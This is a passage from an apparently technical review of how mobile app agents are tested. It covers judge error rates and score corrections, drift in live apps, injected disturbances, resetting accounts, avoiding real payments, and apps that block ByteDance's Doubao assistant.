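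Careful annotators also miss details. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a review of 30 web runs that AgentRewardBench's human annotators had marked as successful. An expert decided that 8 had failed. In one, the task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot.

State checks don't always match human verdicts either. On the AndroidWorld runs in MobileJudgeBench, they agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time. The people labeling the runs may have been wrong in some of the remaining cases. In one task, the agent typed the right text into a note but never saved it, a mistake that is easy to miss on the screen but that a program can detect by reading the phone's files.

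### From error rates to a reported score

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how often the agent really succeeds. Let *r* be the true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the judge passes and *f* the share of failures that it passes. The measured rate *m* is

*m* = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

The first part counts the successes that the judge recognised, and the second adds its false passes. From GRADE's check, *s* = 188/213, or 88.3%, and *f* = 86/666, or 12.9%. An agent with a true rate of 60% would therefore score

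0.60 × 0.883 + 0.40 × 0.129 ≈ 0.58

and one with a true rate of 10% would score

0.10 × 0.883 + 0.90 × 0.129 ≈ 0.20.

The weak agent's score doubles because 90% of its runs are failures, each of which could become a false pass. The strong agent has fewer failures for GRADE to pass by mistake, and loses slightly more through false fails than it gains. The same calculation for the other judges gives these scores:

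| True success rate | GRADE | GRADE with GPT-4o | AutoJudge | MobileBench-OL's written conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 42% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 20% | 47% | 19% | 10% |
| 30% | 36% | 56% | 36% | 29% |
| 60% | 58% | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| 100% | 88% | 89% | 97% | 96% |

A judge's two types of error, passing failed runs and failing successful ones, cancel out when an agent's true success rate is *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of successful runs the judge passes and *f* is the share of failed runs it passes. This rate is about 52% for GRADE and 75% for AutoJudge. Agents below it score too high, and agents above it score too low.

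The errors also narrow the gaps between agents' scores. If the error rates are the same for every agent, a true difference of 10 points becomes 10 × (*s* − *f*) points, which is about 7.5 with GRADE and 4.7 with the GPT-4o version. The agents' order stays the same on average, but chance can more easily reverse the smaller gap.

### Correcting a score

A tester who knows *s* and *f* can turn the formula round to estimate the true rate:

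*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction from the error formula and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, whose names it carries. The correction raises Gemini 3 Flash's AndroidDaily score from 62.0% to (0.620 − 0.129) / (0.883 − 0.129), or about 65%. It lowers Step-GUI-8B's score from 29.1% to about 21%, so the gap between them grows from 33 points to about 44.

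The correction fails for the lowest score in the study. MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7%, and the formula gives a true rate of about −4%, which is impossible. GRADE passed about 34 of the agent's 350 runs, but at a false pass rate of 12.9%, it should have passed about 45 even if the agent had completed none of them. Chance could explain part of this, and this agent's failures were probably also easier to recognise than other agents'.

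Wang and colleagues found good evidence that false pass rates differ between agents. Their simple judge, using GPT-5-mini as its model, passed 37.5% of the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs but only 10.7% of the other three agents' failed runs. The model's favouritism towards its own runs explains at most part of this gap. The other judge models were also worse at spotting this agent's failures, and the researchers saw no general favouritism when they combined all six methods. The GPT-5-mini agent was the strongest of the four, and a strong agent may fail in less obvious ways, such as missing one condition near the end.

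In this case, the usual correction makes the score worse. People found that the GPT-5-mini agent succeeded in 78.4% of its runs, and the judge reported 83.0%. Over all four agents together, the judge passed 95.1% of successes and 14.1% of failures. Putting these averages into the formula gives

(0.830 − 0.141) / (0.951 − 0.141) ≈ 0.851,

which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption, that the judge's error rates stay the same when the model being tested changes.

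According to the same paper, the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, because the formula divides by it. A one-point error in the measured rate becomes a 1.3-point error in the corrected rate with GRADE, and a 2.1-point error with the GPT-4o version. If a judge passes successes and failures equally often, *s* − *f* is zero and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

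Such a judge can still appear to work if the tester reports only how many failures it catches. One small model in Mohammadi's study flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct one. Another judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, so it could not have detected four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with those faults, and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

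The error rates must also describe the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions in conversation, points out that a judge's success at finding types of problem can't be used to correct a rate per turn. Likewise, a phone tester can't use a judge's accuracy on single essential states to correct a success rate for whole runs. In one of the study's batches, the judge reported a problem rate of 0%. The correction can't recover the true rate from that, so only independent human checks could show how many problems the judge had missed.

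Even when the assumptions hold, a corrected score carries extra uncertainty because *s* and *f* are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval for the corrected score and a way to choose which runs people should label to narrow the interval. For Gemini 3 Flash, a simple calculation that treats the AndroidDaily results and the human check as independent gives a range of about 57% to 73% around the corrected 65%, compared with about 57% to 67% around the uncorrected 62%.

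A tester can avoid borrowing error rates from other agents by having people check a random sample of the agent's own runs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* includes a method of this type, called PPI++:

estimated true rate = *h* + *λ* × (*m*_all − *m*_checked)

Here *h* is the success rate people found in the sample, *m*_checked is the judge's rate on the same sample, and *m*_all is its rate on the other runs. The weight *λ* controls how much the judge's verdicts count, and the tester chooses it to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose people check 100 runs and find 40 successes, while the judge passes 46 of the same runs and 48% of the rest. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 40% + (48% − 46%), or 42%. The method requires accurate human labels and a new sample for every agent.

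People can also focus on the runs that a judge can't decide. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a judge that inspects the app before writing its checks and can leave a run undecided. On AndroidWorld, it decided 82% of the runs and was right on 95.1% of those, while an ordinary model judge decided every run and was right on 78.4%. If the same share were undecided on AndroidDaily, people would have to review 63 of an agent's 350 runs. The share could well be higher on live apps, where a judge has less to inspect.

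## What changes in a live app between runs, and how much does it matter?

Agents tested on a live app often face different versions of the same task, because the app, its content and the account keep changing. Their success rates then aren't comparable, even if every run is judged perfectly. Some of these changes only make the test less accurate, but others belong in it, such as pop-ups, because an agent that can't close them is of little use.

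### Changes over seconds, days and weeks

The fastest changes happen while the agent is working. A slow connection leaves a page half loaded, a late advert pushes a list down, or a notification covers a button. Permission requests and update prompts can also interrupt a run. Android remembers most permissions once the user grants them, so the first agent on a fresh phone may see requests that the next agent on that phone does not.

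Prices, stock and timetables can change between runs. Adverts, recommendations and search suggestions may differ at every visit. They depend partly on the account's history, which each agent adds to, so if one agent searches for cables, the next may find cables on the shopping app's front page. *UINavBench* (Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, 2025), Apple's test of agents on 36 iPhone apps, treats tasks that only search or navigate as having no lasting effect, but it doesn't count effects on adverts and recommendations. Logins also expire, and a CAPTCHA may appear when the app's operator suspects that a program is using the account.

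App updates come less often. Companies also run A/B tests, in which some users get a new design and the rest keep the old one, so two phones can show different screens on the same day. If the company assigns designs by account, repeating a run on the same account won't reveal the difference. Sui and colleagues control the app versions and standardise the accounts in AndroidDaily to limit these changes, but the company's servers can still send different content to the same app version. Sui and colleagues describe their success rates as a snapshot, and consider comparisons meaningful between models tested in the same period.

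Feng and colleagues found differences in search suggestions and in shopping carts, and the cart differences can disrupt a run much more. An agent that can't find the suggestion at step 4 of the cable errand only has to type the whole query, but if the cart is unavailable, a task that depends on it may be impossible. Their two cases show that such differences occur, but not how often.

Suggestions can also confuse an agent that doesn't need them. Many apps show a suggested search in pale letters inside the search box. *MobiFlow* describes models that mistook this for text the user had typed and tried to clear it.

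### How drift affects different errands

In shopping and travel apps, the company controls most of the information that determines the right answer. In email and file storage apps, most of that information belongs to the account's owner, so a tester with a dedicated account has more control, and the main source of trouble is changes left by earlier runs.

| App | What changes | How a right answer becomes wrong | How the task becomes impossible |
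|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Prices, ratings, stock, adverts, the cart | A sale makes a different cable the cheapest | The only suitable cable sells out |
| Email | New messages, read and unread status, logins | A newsletter arrives and becomes "the latest email" | An earlier agent has deleted the message |
| Travel | Fares, seats, timetables, dates | The airline adds a cheaper flight | The travel date has passed |
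| File storage | Files left or moved by earlier runs, logins | A leftover copy becomes the newest file | An earlier agent has already moved the file |

Even a small change can matter. If a few bad reviews lower the $4.49 cable's rating from 4.6 to 4.5, it no longer qualifies, and a written condition that names it will pass agents that still choose it and fail those that choose the correct cable. A model judge is more reliable here if it compares the prices and ratings that the agent saw during the run.

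Travel tasks need care with dates. A3 has a task involving a flight on 20 February, which can't be booked for that year once the day has passed. MobileBench-OL's car rental task asks for a car "tomorrow", so it works on any day, but the cars and prices may differ each time.

Earlier runs can make a task easier as well as harder. Wu and colleagues found that once an agent had saved a company address in an app, later runs could skip that part of the set-up. Another task turns on an app's senior mode, which changes the interface for every later task until someone turns it off. Testers can't repeat the task of marking all messages as read, because they can't make the messages unread again. As with the daily sign-in, Wu and colleagues also count a run as a success if the agent finds the task already done.

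### Taps that land on the wrong item

A tap is a pair of coordinates, so it can land on the wrong item if the screen moves before the tap reaches the phone. In the cinema run from AndroidDaily, the list moved while the model was choosing its action, and the tap opened the wrong item. The agent then had to find its way back, and the screen could move again during the delay that came with each extra step.

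Slow models are more exposed to this. Suppose the screen shifts at random, on average once every five minutes. If the model takes *d* seconds to choose an action, the chance of a shift in that time is

1 − e^(−*d*/300)

If the screen shifts once every five minutes on average, a rate invented for illustration, then Step-GUI-30A3, which averaged 2.0 seconds per step on AndroidDaily, has a 0.7% chance of encountering a shift during any one step. The chance is 4.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 14.7 seconds, and 9.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 30 seconds. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one shift is about 6% for Step-GUI, 39% for Flash and 63% for Pro. Many shifts would not move the target. Real shifts also tend to cluster just after a page opens, so a short pause before the screenshot can prevent some of the errors they cause. Wu and colleagues wait three seconds after every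 action.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested this fault in isolation. They built five small tasks and ran each with the interface live and with it paused while the model was processing. In one live task, a banner appeared after two seconds and moved the button the agent had to click. Qwen3.8-27B missed the button in all 100 trials when the program used the model's original coordinates, but hit it every time when the program looked up the button's new position just before clicking.

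A click can arrive before the deadline and still miss a moving target. With a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, the same model succeeded in every paused trial but in no live ones, even though its clicks were on time. Asking the model to decide again from a newer screenshot worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. It never worked when the balloon kept moving at 4 pixels per second, because the balloon had moved again by the time the model answered.

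Some failures happen because the agent responds too late. In another task, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, but the model took 5.3 seconds to respond. These experiments don't show how often real apps cause such failures.

Taps can also fail when nothing on the screen has moved. *Coati* (2026), which describes an agent that runs as an Android app, reports that some lists ignored taps sent through Android's accessibility service. One app ignored presses of 50 milliseconds or longer just after it opened, so the agent's developers shortened its taps to 20 milliseconds. An agent that doesn't notice a failed tap can lose track of which screen it's on. *MobiFlow* describes models that carried on as if the next page had opened when it hadn't.

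A judge may struggle to identify these faults from still images, because if a list shifts just before a tap, it can look as if the agent chose the wrong cinema. *How GUI Agents Fail* uses continuous video of physical phones to capture loading, pop-ups and content changes between decisions.

### Disturbances added on purpose

MobileBench-OL repeats its 310 Base tasks on real phones with artificial disturbances, because researchers can't tell how well an agent copes with drift just by waiting for it to happen. Each step has a 20% chance of a disturbance, so a six-step task has about a 74% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8⁶).

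The program can interfere by carrying out the agent's action twice, skipping it, showing a loading page, or covering the screen with a pop-up. The loading pages and pop-ups are images prepared in advance for each app, and the real app keeps running underneath. If the agent taps during a loading page instead of waiting, the tap goes through to the hidden page. A pop-up stays until the agent taps the correct place to close it.

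The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Undisturbed | All disturbed tasks | Repeated action | Skipped action | Delay | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 41.6 |
| UI-TARS | 46.8 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 37.2 | 46.1 | 37.7 |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5 | 37.4 | 49.4 | 43.6 | 40.8 | 15.6 |
| M3A | 40.6 | 16.5 | 22.8 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
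| T3A | 21.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

UI-TARS-1.5 did about as well with repeated, skipped or delayed actions as it did undisturbed, so pop-ups account for almost all of its drop in performance. The disturbances also reversed the order of M3A and Qwen2.5-VL. M3A led by 9 points on the undisturbed tasks but trailed by more than 14 on the disturbed ones.

The percentages for each type of disturbance fit groups of 76 to 79 tasks that add up to 310, so each task apparently had only one type. With groups this small, the margin of error is around 11 percentage points either way, and some groups may contain harder tasks. Unlike many real pop-ups, the ones in the test can't be dismissed with the back button. Wu and colleagues chose the 20% rate, so the results show how agents respond to disturbances but not how much disturbances lower their success rate in ordinary use.

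*D-GARA* adds interruptions whose consequences depend on the agent's response. It has 152 tasks in eight commercial apps, including JD.com, Amazon and the travel app Ctrip, running on a simulated Android phone. A program monitors the text on the screen and uses it to time the interruptions. In the map app Amap, for example, a request for the user's location can appear once the screen shows at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine". Accepting the request leads to the phone's settings, and refusing it closes the app.

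About 71% of the interruptions concern the network or the phone's resources, such as a lost Wi-Fi connection or a low battery. The rest are app crashes and freezes, permission requests, and prompts to update the app or give feedback. Every model completed fewer tasks when interrupted.

| Model | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions | Robust success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
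| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The robust success rate takes the tasks a model completed without interruptions and gives the share it also completed with them. It probably overstates how much interruptions hurt the models. Gemini completed 122 tasks without interruptions and 90 of the same tasks with them, which gives 73.8%. But it completed 104 tasks with interruptions in all, including 14 it had failed without them. The interruptions are unlikely to have helped with many of those 14. Gemini probably did better by chance on a second attempt, and some of the 32 tasks it lost must also have failed by chance.

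Agents handled interruptions much better when they could dismiss them. An update prompt usually offers both "Install Now" and "Close", and agents tended to choose "Close". When they had to take the more complicated option, such as installing the update and finding their way back, Qwen2.5-VL's robust success rate fell from 96.2% to 41.3%, and AgentCPM-GUI's from 82.4% to 9.3%.

A crash can also leave an agent with an outdated memory. In one D-GARA run, GPT-4o typed a search term, and then the app crashed. GPT-4o reopened the app and returned to the search page, but tapped the search button without typing the term again. The search box now held a recommended search, so the task failed.

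Logins and CAPTCHAs need a different response because the agent often can't deal with them alone. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes both among its seven types of anomaly. The others are adverts, cookie notices, loading delays, lost connections and actions that have no effect. Agents can choose to wait or ask for human help. The dataset has 5,318 tasks from 392 websites and Windows programs, and 200 of the tasks contain an anomaly.

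UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.6% of the normal tasks and 4.7% of the abnormal ones. The desktop agent CogAgent fell from 14.4% to 2.1%. The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the drop may be because the abnormal tasks were harder. The test also uses recorded screens and requires every action to match a single path, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the agents would recover on a live phone. In one case, when a login page appeared on the classified-ads site 58.com, UI-TARS tried to open the site again, which would have kept bringing it back to the login page.

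Disturbances can also come from outside the app. *MobileExplorer* (2026) adds alarms, messages, calls and app notifications to a stopwatch task, and the agent has to return to the stopwatch before it can continue.

### How much results change when testers repeat the tasks

Results vary even when the app hardly changes. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) ran 361 desktop tasks three times with each of six models. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks scored zero on at least one run and above zero on another. The first screens could differ between clean resets one minute apart.

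Wu and colleagues repeated the Base tasks of MobileBench-OL on real phones. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61.0% of them in one attempt and 73.9% at least once in five attempts. About 40 of the 310 tasks therefore failed in the main test but succeeded on another attempt. The apps may have changed between attempts, or the model may have acted differently on the same screen. Since the desktop results varied to a similar extent, much of the variation probably doesn't come from live content.

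This affects how to read the study's retest on newer app versions two months later, when results changed by no more than 5%. If a task succeeds with probability *p* each time, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and three runs fail to all agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). Two runs therefore disagree two-thirds as often as three, and the desktop figures suggest that they would do so on about 8% to 14% of tasks. On 310 tasks, chance alone would usually move the overall success rate by up to 3 or 4 points.

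A change of up to 5% is barely larger than that, so the retest gives no sign that two months of updates did much harm overall. Some tasks could still have become harder and others easier without changing the average. Two months is also short compared with the life of a published test, and a major redesign could have a much larger effect.

### Which changes belong in the test

Testers can judge a change by asking whether a competent person could still complete the task on that phone at that moment. A person can close an advert, wait for a slow page or find a button that has moved, so an agent should be able to as well. If the product has sold out or the flight date has passed, nobody could complete the task, so the tester should replace it or exclude the run, unless the test is meant to check whether the agent reports the problem honestly.

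When a login has expired, only the user can supply the password. A tester can score the agent's request for help as the right response without counting the purchase as complete.

Agrawal and colleagues silence several system notifications and dialogs to make their iPhone tests repeatable, while Wu and colleagues add pop-ups to measure how well agents recover. Silencing interruptions is reasonable when testing whether an agent can find the right settings menu, but it would overstate how well the agent works on an ordinary phone.

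Good agents differ from weak ones largely in how well they recover from problems. In Sui and colleagues' logs, general-purpose models such as Gemini coped better with slow pages, pop-ups and shifting content than models trained specifically to operate apps. The specialized models more often continued down the wrong path or got stuck in a loop, and the researchers attribute much of the gap in success rates to this difference. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, 51.24% of successful runs included a detour or a loop, so an agent that never recovered from a wrong turn would complete far fewer tasks.

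Even a disturbance that belongs in the test can make a comparison unfair if one agent encounters it more often. Pop-ups lowered UI-TARS-1.5's success rate by about 19 percentage points. If they lowered the success rates of two equally good agents by that much, and one agent saw pop-ups on 30% of its tasks while the other saw them on 10%, their overall scores would differ by nearly 4 points (0.2 × 19).

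Testers can reduce this unfairness by alternating the agents on each task instead of testing one this week and the other the next. Wu and colleagues likewise advise testing both agents at the same time when comparing them on the latest app versions. Alternating doesn't remove differences between accounts, so the agents should also swap phones and accounts partway through. Otherwise, if an app is split-testing a new design, one agent could use the new design throughout while the other used the old one.

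## How do testers restore accounts and avoid real payments and messages?

When two agents take turns on the same account, the second starts with whatever the first left behind. After a successful run of the cable errand, the cart holds two cables. If the next agent repeats the same steps, the cart will hold four, and a judge who looks only at the cart will fail the run. A more careful agent might notice the two cables, decide the job is already done and stop. If the first agent had never found a cable, the second would have started with an empty cart, so the second agent's task depends partly on how well the first one did.

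On a simulated app, testers reload the data between runs. On a live app, they either undo each change through the app's own buttons or choose tasks that leave little to undo. For example, if an agent has added items to a shopping cart, the tester usually has to open the cart and delete them, as any customer would.

### Undoing tasks with another agent

For MobileBench-OL, Wu and colleagues wrote inverse tasks, which tell an agent how to reverse what an earlier task did. One test task is to turn on senior mode in the shopping app Pinduoduo. Its inverse tells the agent to open the personal page from the lower right corner and look for a "Close Large Text" button at the top. If the button is there, the agent taps it and turns off senior mode. If not, senior mode is already off and the agent stops.

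They sort the tasks into four groups according to the reset they need.

| Reset | Example of a test task | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For one task | Turn on Pinduoduo's senior mode | An agent turns it off |
| Shared within an app | Search the news app Toutiao for today's gold price | An agent clears the search history once for all the search tasks |
| Not needed | Open the first article in Toutiao's picture channel and like it | Nothing |
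| Impossible | Mark all Bilibili messages as read | Nothing, but the success condition also accepts messages that are already read |

The third example is questionable because the like stays on the account. If the next agent finds the same article at the top, tapping the like button could remove the like. The top article probably changes often enough to make this rare.

After each round of testing, UI-TARS-1.5 carries out 255 inverse tasks to undo the changes. People checked one set of these resets and found that between 92.3% and 96.9% had worked, depending on the group of test tasks. About 14 of the 255 failed. On the Base tasks, the model succeeded at 96.9% of the resets but only 61.0% of the original tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from the reset instructions, which describe where each button is and what it looks like. Some resets may also have had nothing to undo, because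 a failed run often leaves a setting unchanged.

An automatic check missed at least two failed resets in the tasks with added disturbances. It judged 62 of 65 resets successful, while people judged only 60 successful.

The resets also come after a whole round, not after each task. Each of the 12 popular apps has 20 to 30 Base tasks, so a product that an agent adds to the cart in one task could still be there in a later one. None of the 255 resets is for the long tasks, although one long task requires the agent to like a video, save it and post a reply.

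### Failed resets over several rounds

Let *q* be the share of resets that fail in each round. If every failure lasts until a person repairs it, and nobody does, the share of items in the wrong state after *k* rounds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

The table uses the lowest, average and highest failure rates from the human check.

| Rounds without repair | *q* = 3.1% | *q* = 5.5% | *q* = 7.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
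| 1 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| 11 | 29% | 46% | 59% |

Wu and colleagues tested 12 agents. If the agents took turns on one phone, the last one would start after 11 rounds of resets. At the average failure rate, about 118 of the 255 items would be in the wrong state by that point.

That is the worst case, because a later reset can repair an earlier failure. For example, the inverse task for senior mode specifies the app's final state, so it works however many times an earlier agent turned the mode on. If all failures were random, only about 14 items would be wrong at the start of each round. But some failures may have a lasting cause, such as an instruction that doesn't match the app. If one failure in five did, about 11% of items would be stuck in the wrong state after 11 rounds.

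A failed reset can make both careless and careful agents fail a task. For example, if the task is to turn on Bilibili's message filter and the filter is already on, an agent that taps the switch without checking will turn it off. An agent that checks first will correctly leave it on, but may fail a written condition that requires a tap.

### Prepared phones and accounts

Agrawal and colleagues restore their iPhone apps with fixed programs instead of an agent. Before each run in their test, UINavBench, a program installs the apps on a physical iPhone, sets up the accounts and adds any data the task needs, such as a note about concerts for a task that involves deleting one.

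The method of cleaning up afterwards depends on where the agent's changes are stored and who can see them.

| Type of change | Example | How the testers undo it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Searching or moving between pages | Nothing to undo |
| Local | Setting an alarm | Resetting the phone |
| External and private | Creating a note in a cloud account | A program operates the app |
| External and public | Following a podcast | A program operates the app |

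A shopping cart belongs in the third row because it is stored on the company's servers, so resetting the phone wouldn't empty it. To empty the cart, a fixed program is more predictable than an agent but can fail if the app's layout changes. An agent may find a button that has moved, but it may also tap the wrong thing.

Some effects remain even after a careful clean-up. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a large test that plays a song many times on a streaming service can artificially raise the song's popularity. They designed their 116 tasks to have few side effects and left out tasks that are hard to reverse or could have a serious impact.

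MobileBench-OL uses three physical phones, each with all 80 apps installed and logged in to real, verified accounts. Fixed app versions keep the buttons where the inverse tasks need them, unless the servers send a different design. Wu and colleagues say that other researchers can log in with any account without affecting the results. That seems doubtful for tasks involving carts or recommendations, which depend on the account's history.

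For AndroidDaily, Sui and colleagues rely partly on a human monitor to prevent actions that a reset could not undo, such as sending a message to a stranger. Testing one agent could require up to 233 hours of supervision, although one person might be able to watch several phones at once.

### A fleet of phones

Alibaba's researchers run MobileWorld-Real on a fleet of over 100 physical phones with more than 150 apps, which they also use to train their agent. Their *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a scheduler that monitors the phones, apps, accounts, network connections and screens, reserves a working combination for each task, and moves the task elsewhere if something breaks. On 100 phones, AndroidDaily's 350 tasks would take at most 2 hours and 40 minutes, instead of 233 hours on one phone.

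Each phone can also run several apps at once on virtual screens. A controller links each screen to one agent, so that the agent receives the right screenshots and taps in the right app. But two agents using the same shopping account would still share a cart, so the scheduler has to assign accounts as carefully as phones.

When the scheduler finds a faulty phone, it stops sending tasks there until a person has inspected it. A model judge helps find faults by separating the agent's mistakes from environment errors. If the judge classifies an environment error as the agent's mistake, the agent loses a point and the faulty phone may stay in use. AutoJudge missed about a third of the environment errors when people checked its results.

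A separate program called the User Agent plays the part of the phone's owner. It can supply missing details and confirm sensitive actions, and it hands the phone to a person for steps such as CAPTCHAs. On the fleet, a person can also take over logins and payments. The agent being tested then continues from the screen where the person stopped. Such a run can test whether the agent asks for help at the right moment and continues correctly, but not whether it could have completed the person's step itself.

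Even with a large fleet, testers can't recreate every account history, so MobileWorld-Real avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, the state of a cart, a bank card or anything else that testers can't reliably set or restore. This makes the test easier to repeat but leaves out common errands, such as returning shoes or checking when a parcel will arrive. Repeating an earlier coffee order, which Singh had Gemini do on a Pixel phone, would be hard to include for the same reason.

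### Stopping before the last step

Many tests ask the agent to prepare a transaction without completing it. In MobileBench-OL's courier task, the agent fills in the order, checks the price and stops before submitting. A person needs 22 steps to get that far, so the task still tests much of what a user would want the agent to do.

UINavBench leaves out tasks that require payment. AndroidDaily includes purchases and bookings, but its guidelines forbid certain irreversible actions, such as making a final payment or messaging an unrelated person.

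A test that ends at the cart can't show how an agent would handle checkout, where the steps are short but can be difficult. A checkout page may offer several addresses, delivery times, vouchers and payment methods. The total may rise when the shop adds postage. After the agent taps "Pay", a slow connection may leave the page unchanged, and an agent that taps again could place a second order.

The chance of completing a whole purchase is

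P(complete) = P(reach checkout) × P(finish, given that it reached checkout)

A test that stops at checkout measures only how often an agent gets that far. If an agent reaches checkout on 60% of its tasks and would finish 90% of those correctly, it would complete 54% of the purchases. The 90% is a made-up figure, and a test that never lets the agent pay provides no evidence for the real one.

Gemini left the final payment to the user in Singh's grocery and coffee orders, so a test that stops before payment matches how people would use it. Skipping payment is a more serious omission when testing an assistant that pays by itself.

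Messages are easier to test safely, because the tester can choose who receives them. One MobileBench-OL task sends a picture to the automated assistant in the work app DingTalk, so the agent goes through every step of sending it without bothering anyone. But another task publishes a public note on NetEase Cloud Music that wishes people luck with their exams. If 12 agents succeed, the account will have posted the same note 12 times, and deleting the notes won't help if other users have already seen them.

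### Apps that refuse agents

A well-prepared account doesn't help if the app blocks agents from operating it. This became a public dispute in China in December 2025, after ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a prototype with the Doubao assistant built in. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that users who tried to run WeChat through the assistant saw a warning about the login environment before WeChat logged them out. According to Caixin Global (2025), the restrictions spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings. ByteDance turned off the assistant's control of WeChat and limited its use in financial and gaming apps.

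WeChat denied targeting the Doubao Phone Assistant. A representative suggested that the phone might have triggered existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant* (2026).

ByteDance tried to prevent such disputes when it launched the consumer version in September 2026. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) describes a new protocol, SAEP, that lets an app's developer limit automated use. A developer can forbid it entirely or forbid only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating taps and typing, or changing content, as 罗 (2026) explains in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*.

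For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps, and a few others whose developers had agreed, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. After that, ByteDance began opening it to apps that hadn't refused. By the end of 14 October, 155 apps had refused, including 66 linked to Tencent and 23 linked to Alibaba, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026). People can still use the apps that refused by hand on a Doubao phone.

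The list doesn't give each developer's reasons, but press reports suggest several. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) cites concerns about private messages on social apps, payments and refunds on shopping apps, identity checks at banks, and fairness in competitive games. Banks also couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, adds that nobody has settled who is responsible if malicious software takes over an authorised agent.

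The companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. An assistant that opens an app only to complete an errand reduces the time its user spends there. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist quoted by Singapore Management University, warns that this threatens apps' advertising income. Lawfare reports that defenders of the Doubao phone dismiss the security objections as a cover for commercial rivalry. Both explanations can be true, because an agent that can spend a user's money is a security risk and can also send the user to a competitor.

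CCTV News presents the assistant as a way to meet users' needs across apps that don't share data. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the broadcaster that security systems often treat an agent as malicious automation even when its user has authorized it. ByteDance says it will respect any developer's refusal.

SAEP applies only to Doubao's assistant, so it doesn't prevent a researcher from controlling the same app through ADB. The app's terms may still forbid this. For example, 吕 notes that Tencent Games bans unauthorised third-party software from its games. Sui and colleagues encourage anyone extending AndroidDaily to new apps to follow the terms of service.

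Security controls can also disrupt a test without notice. On 24 September, Honor of Kings showed some owners of the new Nubia phone a warning about their device when they signed in, then logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had done nothing in the game, and Yicai Global reported in October that the cause was still unknown. If the phone itself triggered the controls, a tester could lose access to a prepared account before the agent did anything.

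Refusals would already make existing tests hard to repeat with Doubao. Three of the 12 popular apps in MobileBench-OL (Pinduoduo, QQ and Amap) are on the list. With 20 to 30 tasks per app, they account for 60 to 90 of the 310 Base tasks. If Doubao completed 80% of the remaining tasks, it would score 80% with the blocked apps left out, but only 57% to 65% if blocked tasks counted as failures. The first score measures how well the assistant works where it has permission, and the second is closer to what a buyer who uses all 12 apps would experience.

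ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday, so the apps the assistant can use can change during a long test. Access can also differ between agents. If Alibaba let its own agent use Taobao but refused Doubao, a comparison on Taobao would reflect Alibaba's permissions as well as the agents' ability.

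## Do results in simulated apps carry over to live ones?

Simulated apps avoid most of the trouble with accounts, payments and refusals, and a tester can even let the agent pay. But the results are a useful guide to real use only if agents that do well in the simulated app also do well in the live one. Researchers have tested this by training an agent in simulated apps and then running it on a real phone. Another check is whether the same models rank in the same order in both settings.

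### AndroidWorld and its resets

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the model for most resettable phone tests. It has 116 tasks for 20 apps, all of which are either open-source or part of Android itself. The apps run on an emulated Pixel 6 with a fixed version of Android. Before each task, a program sets the phone's clock to 15:34 on 15 October 2023 and loads the data the task needs. After the run, it checks the result and cleans up.

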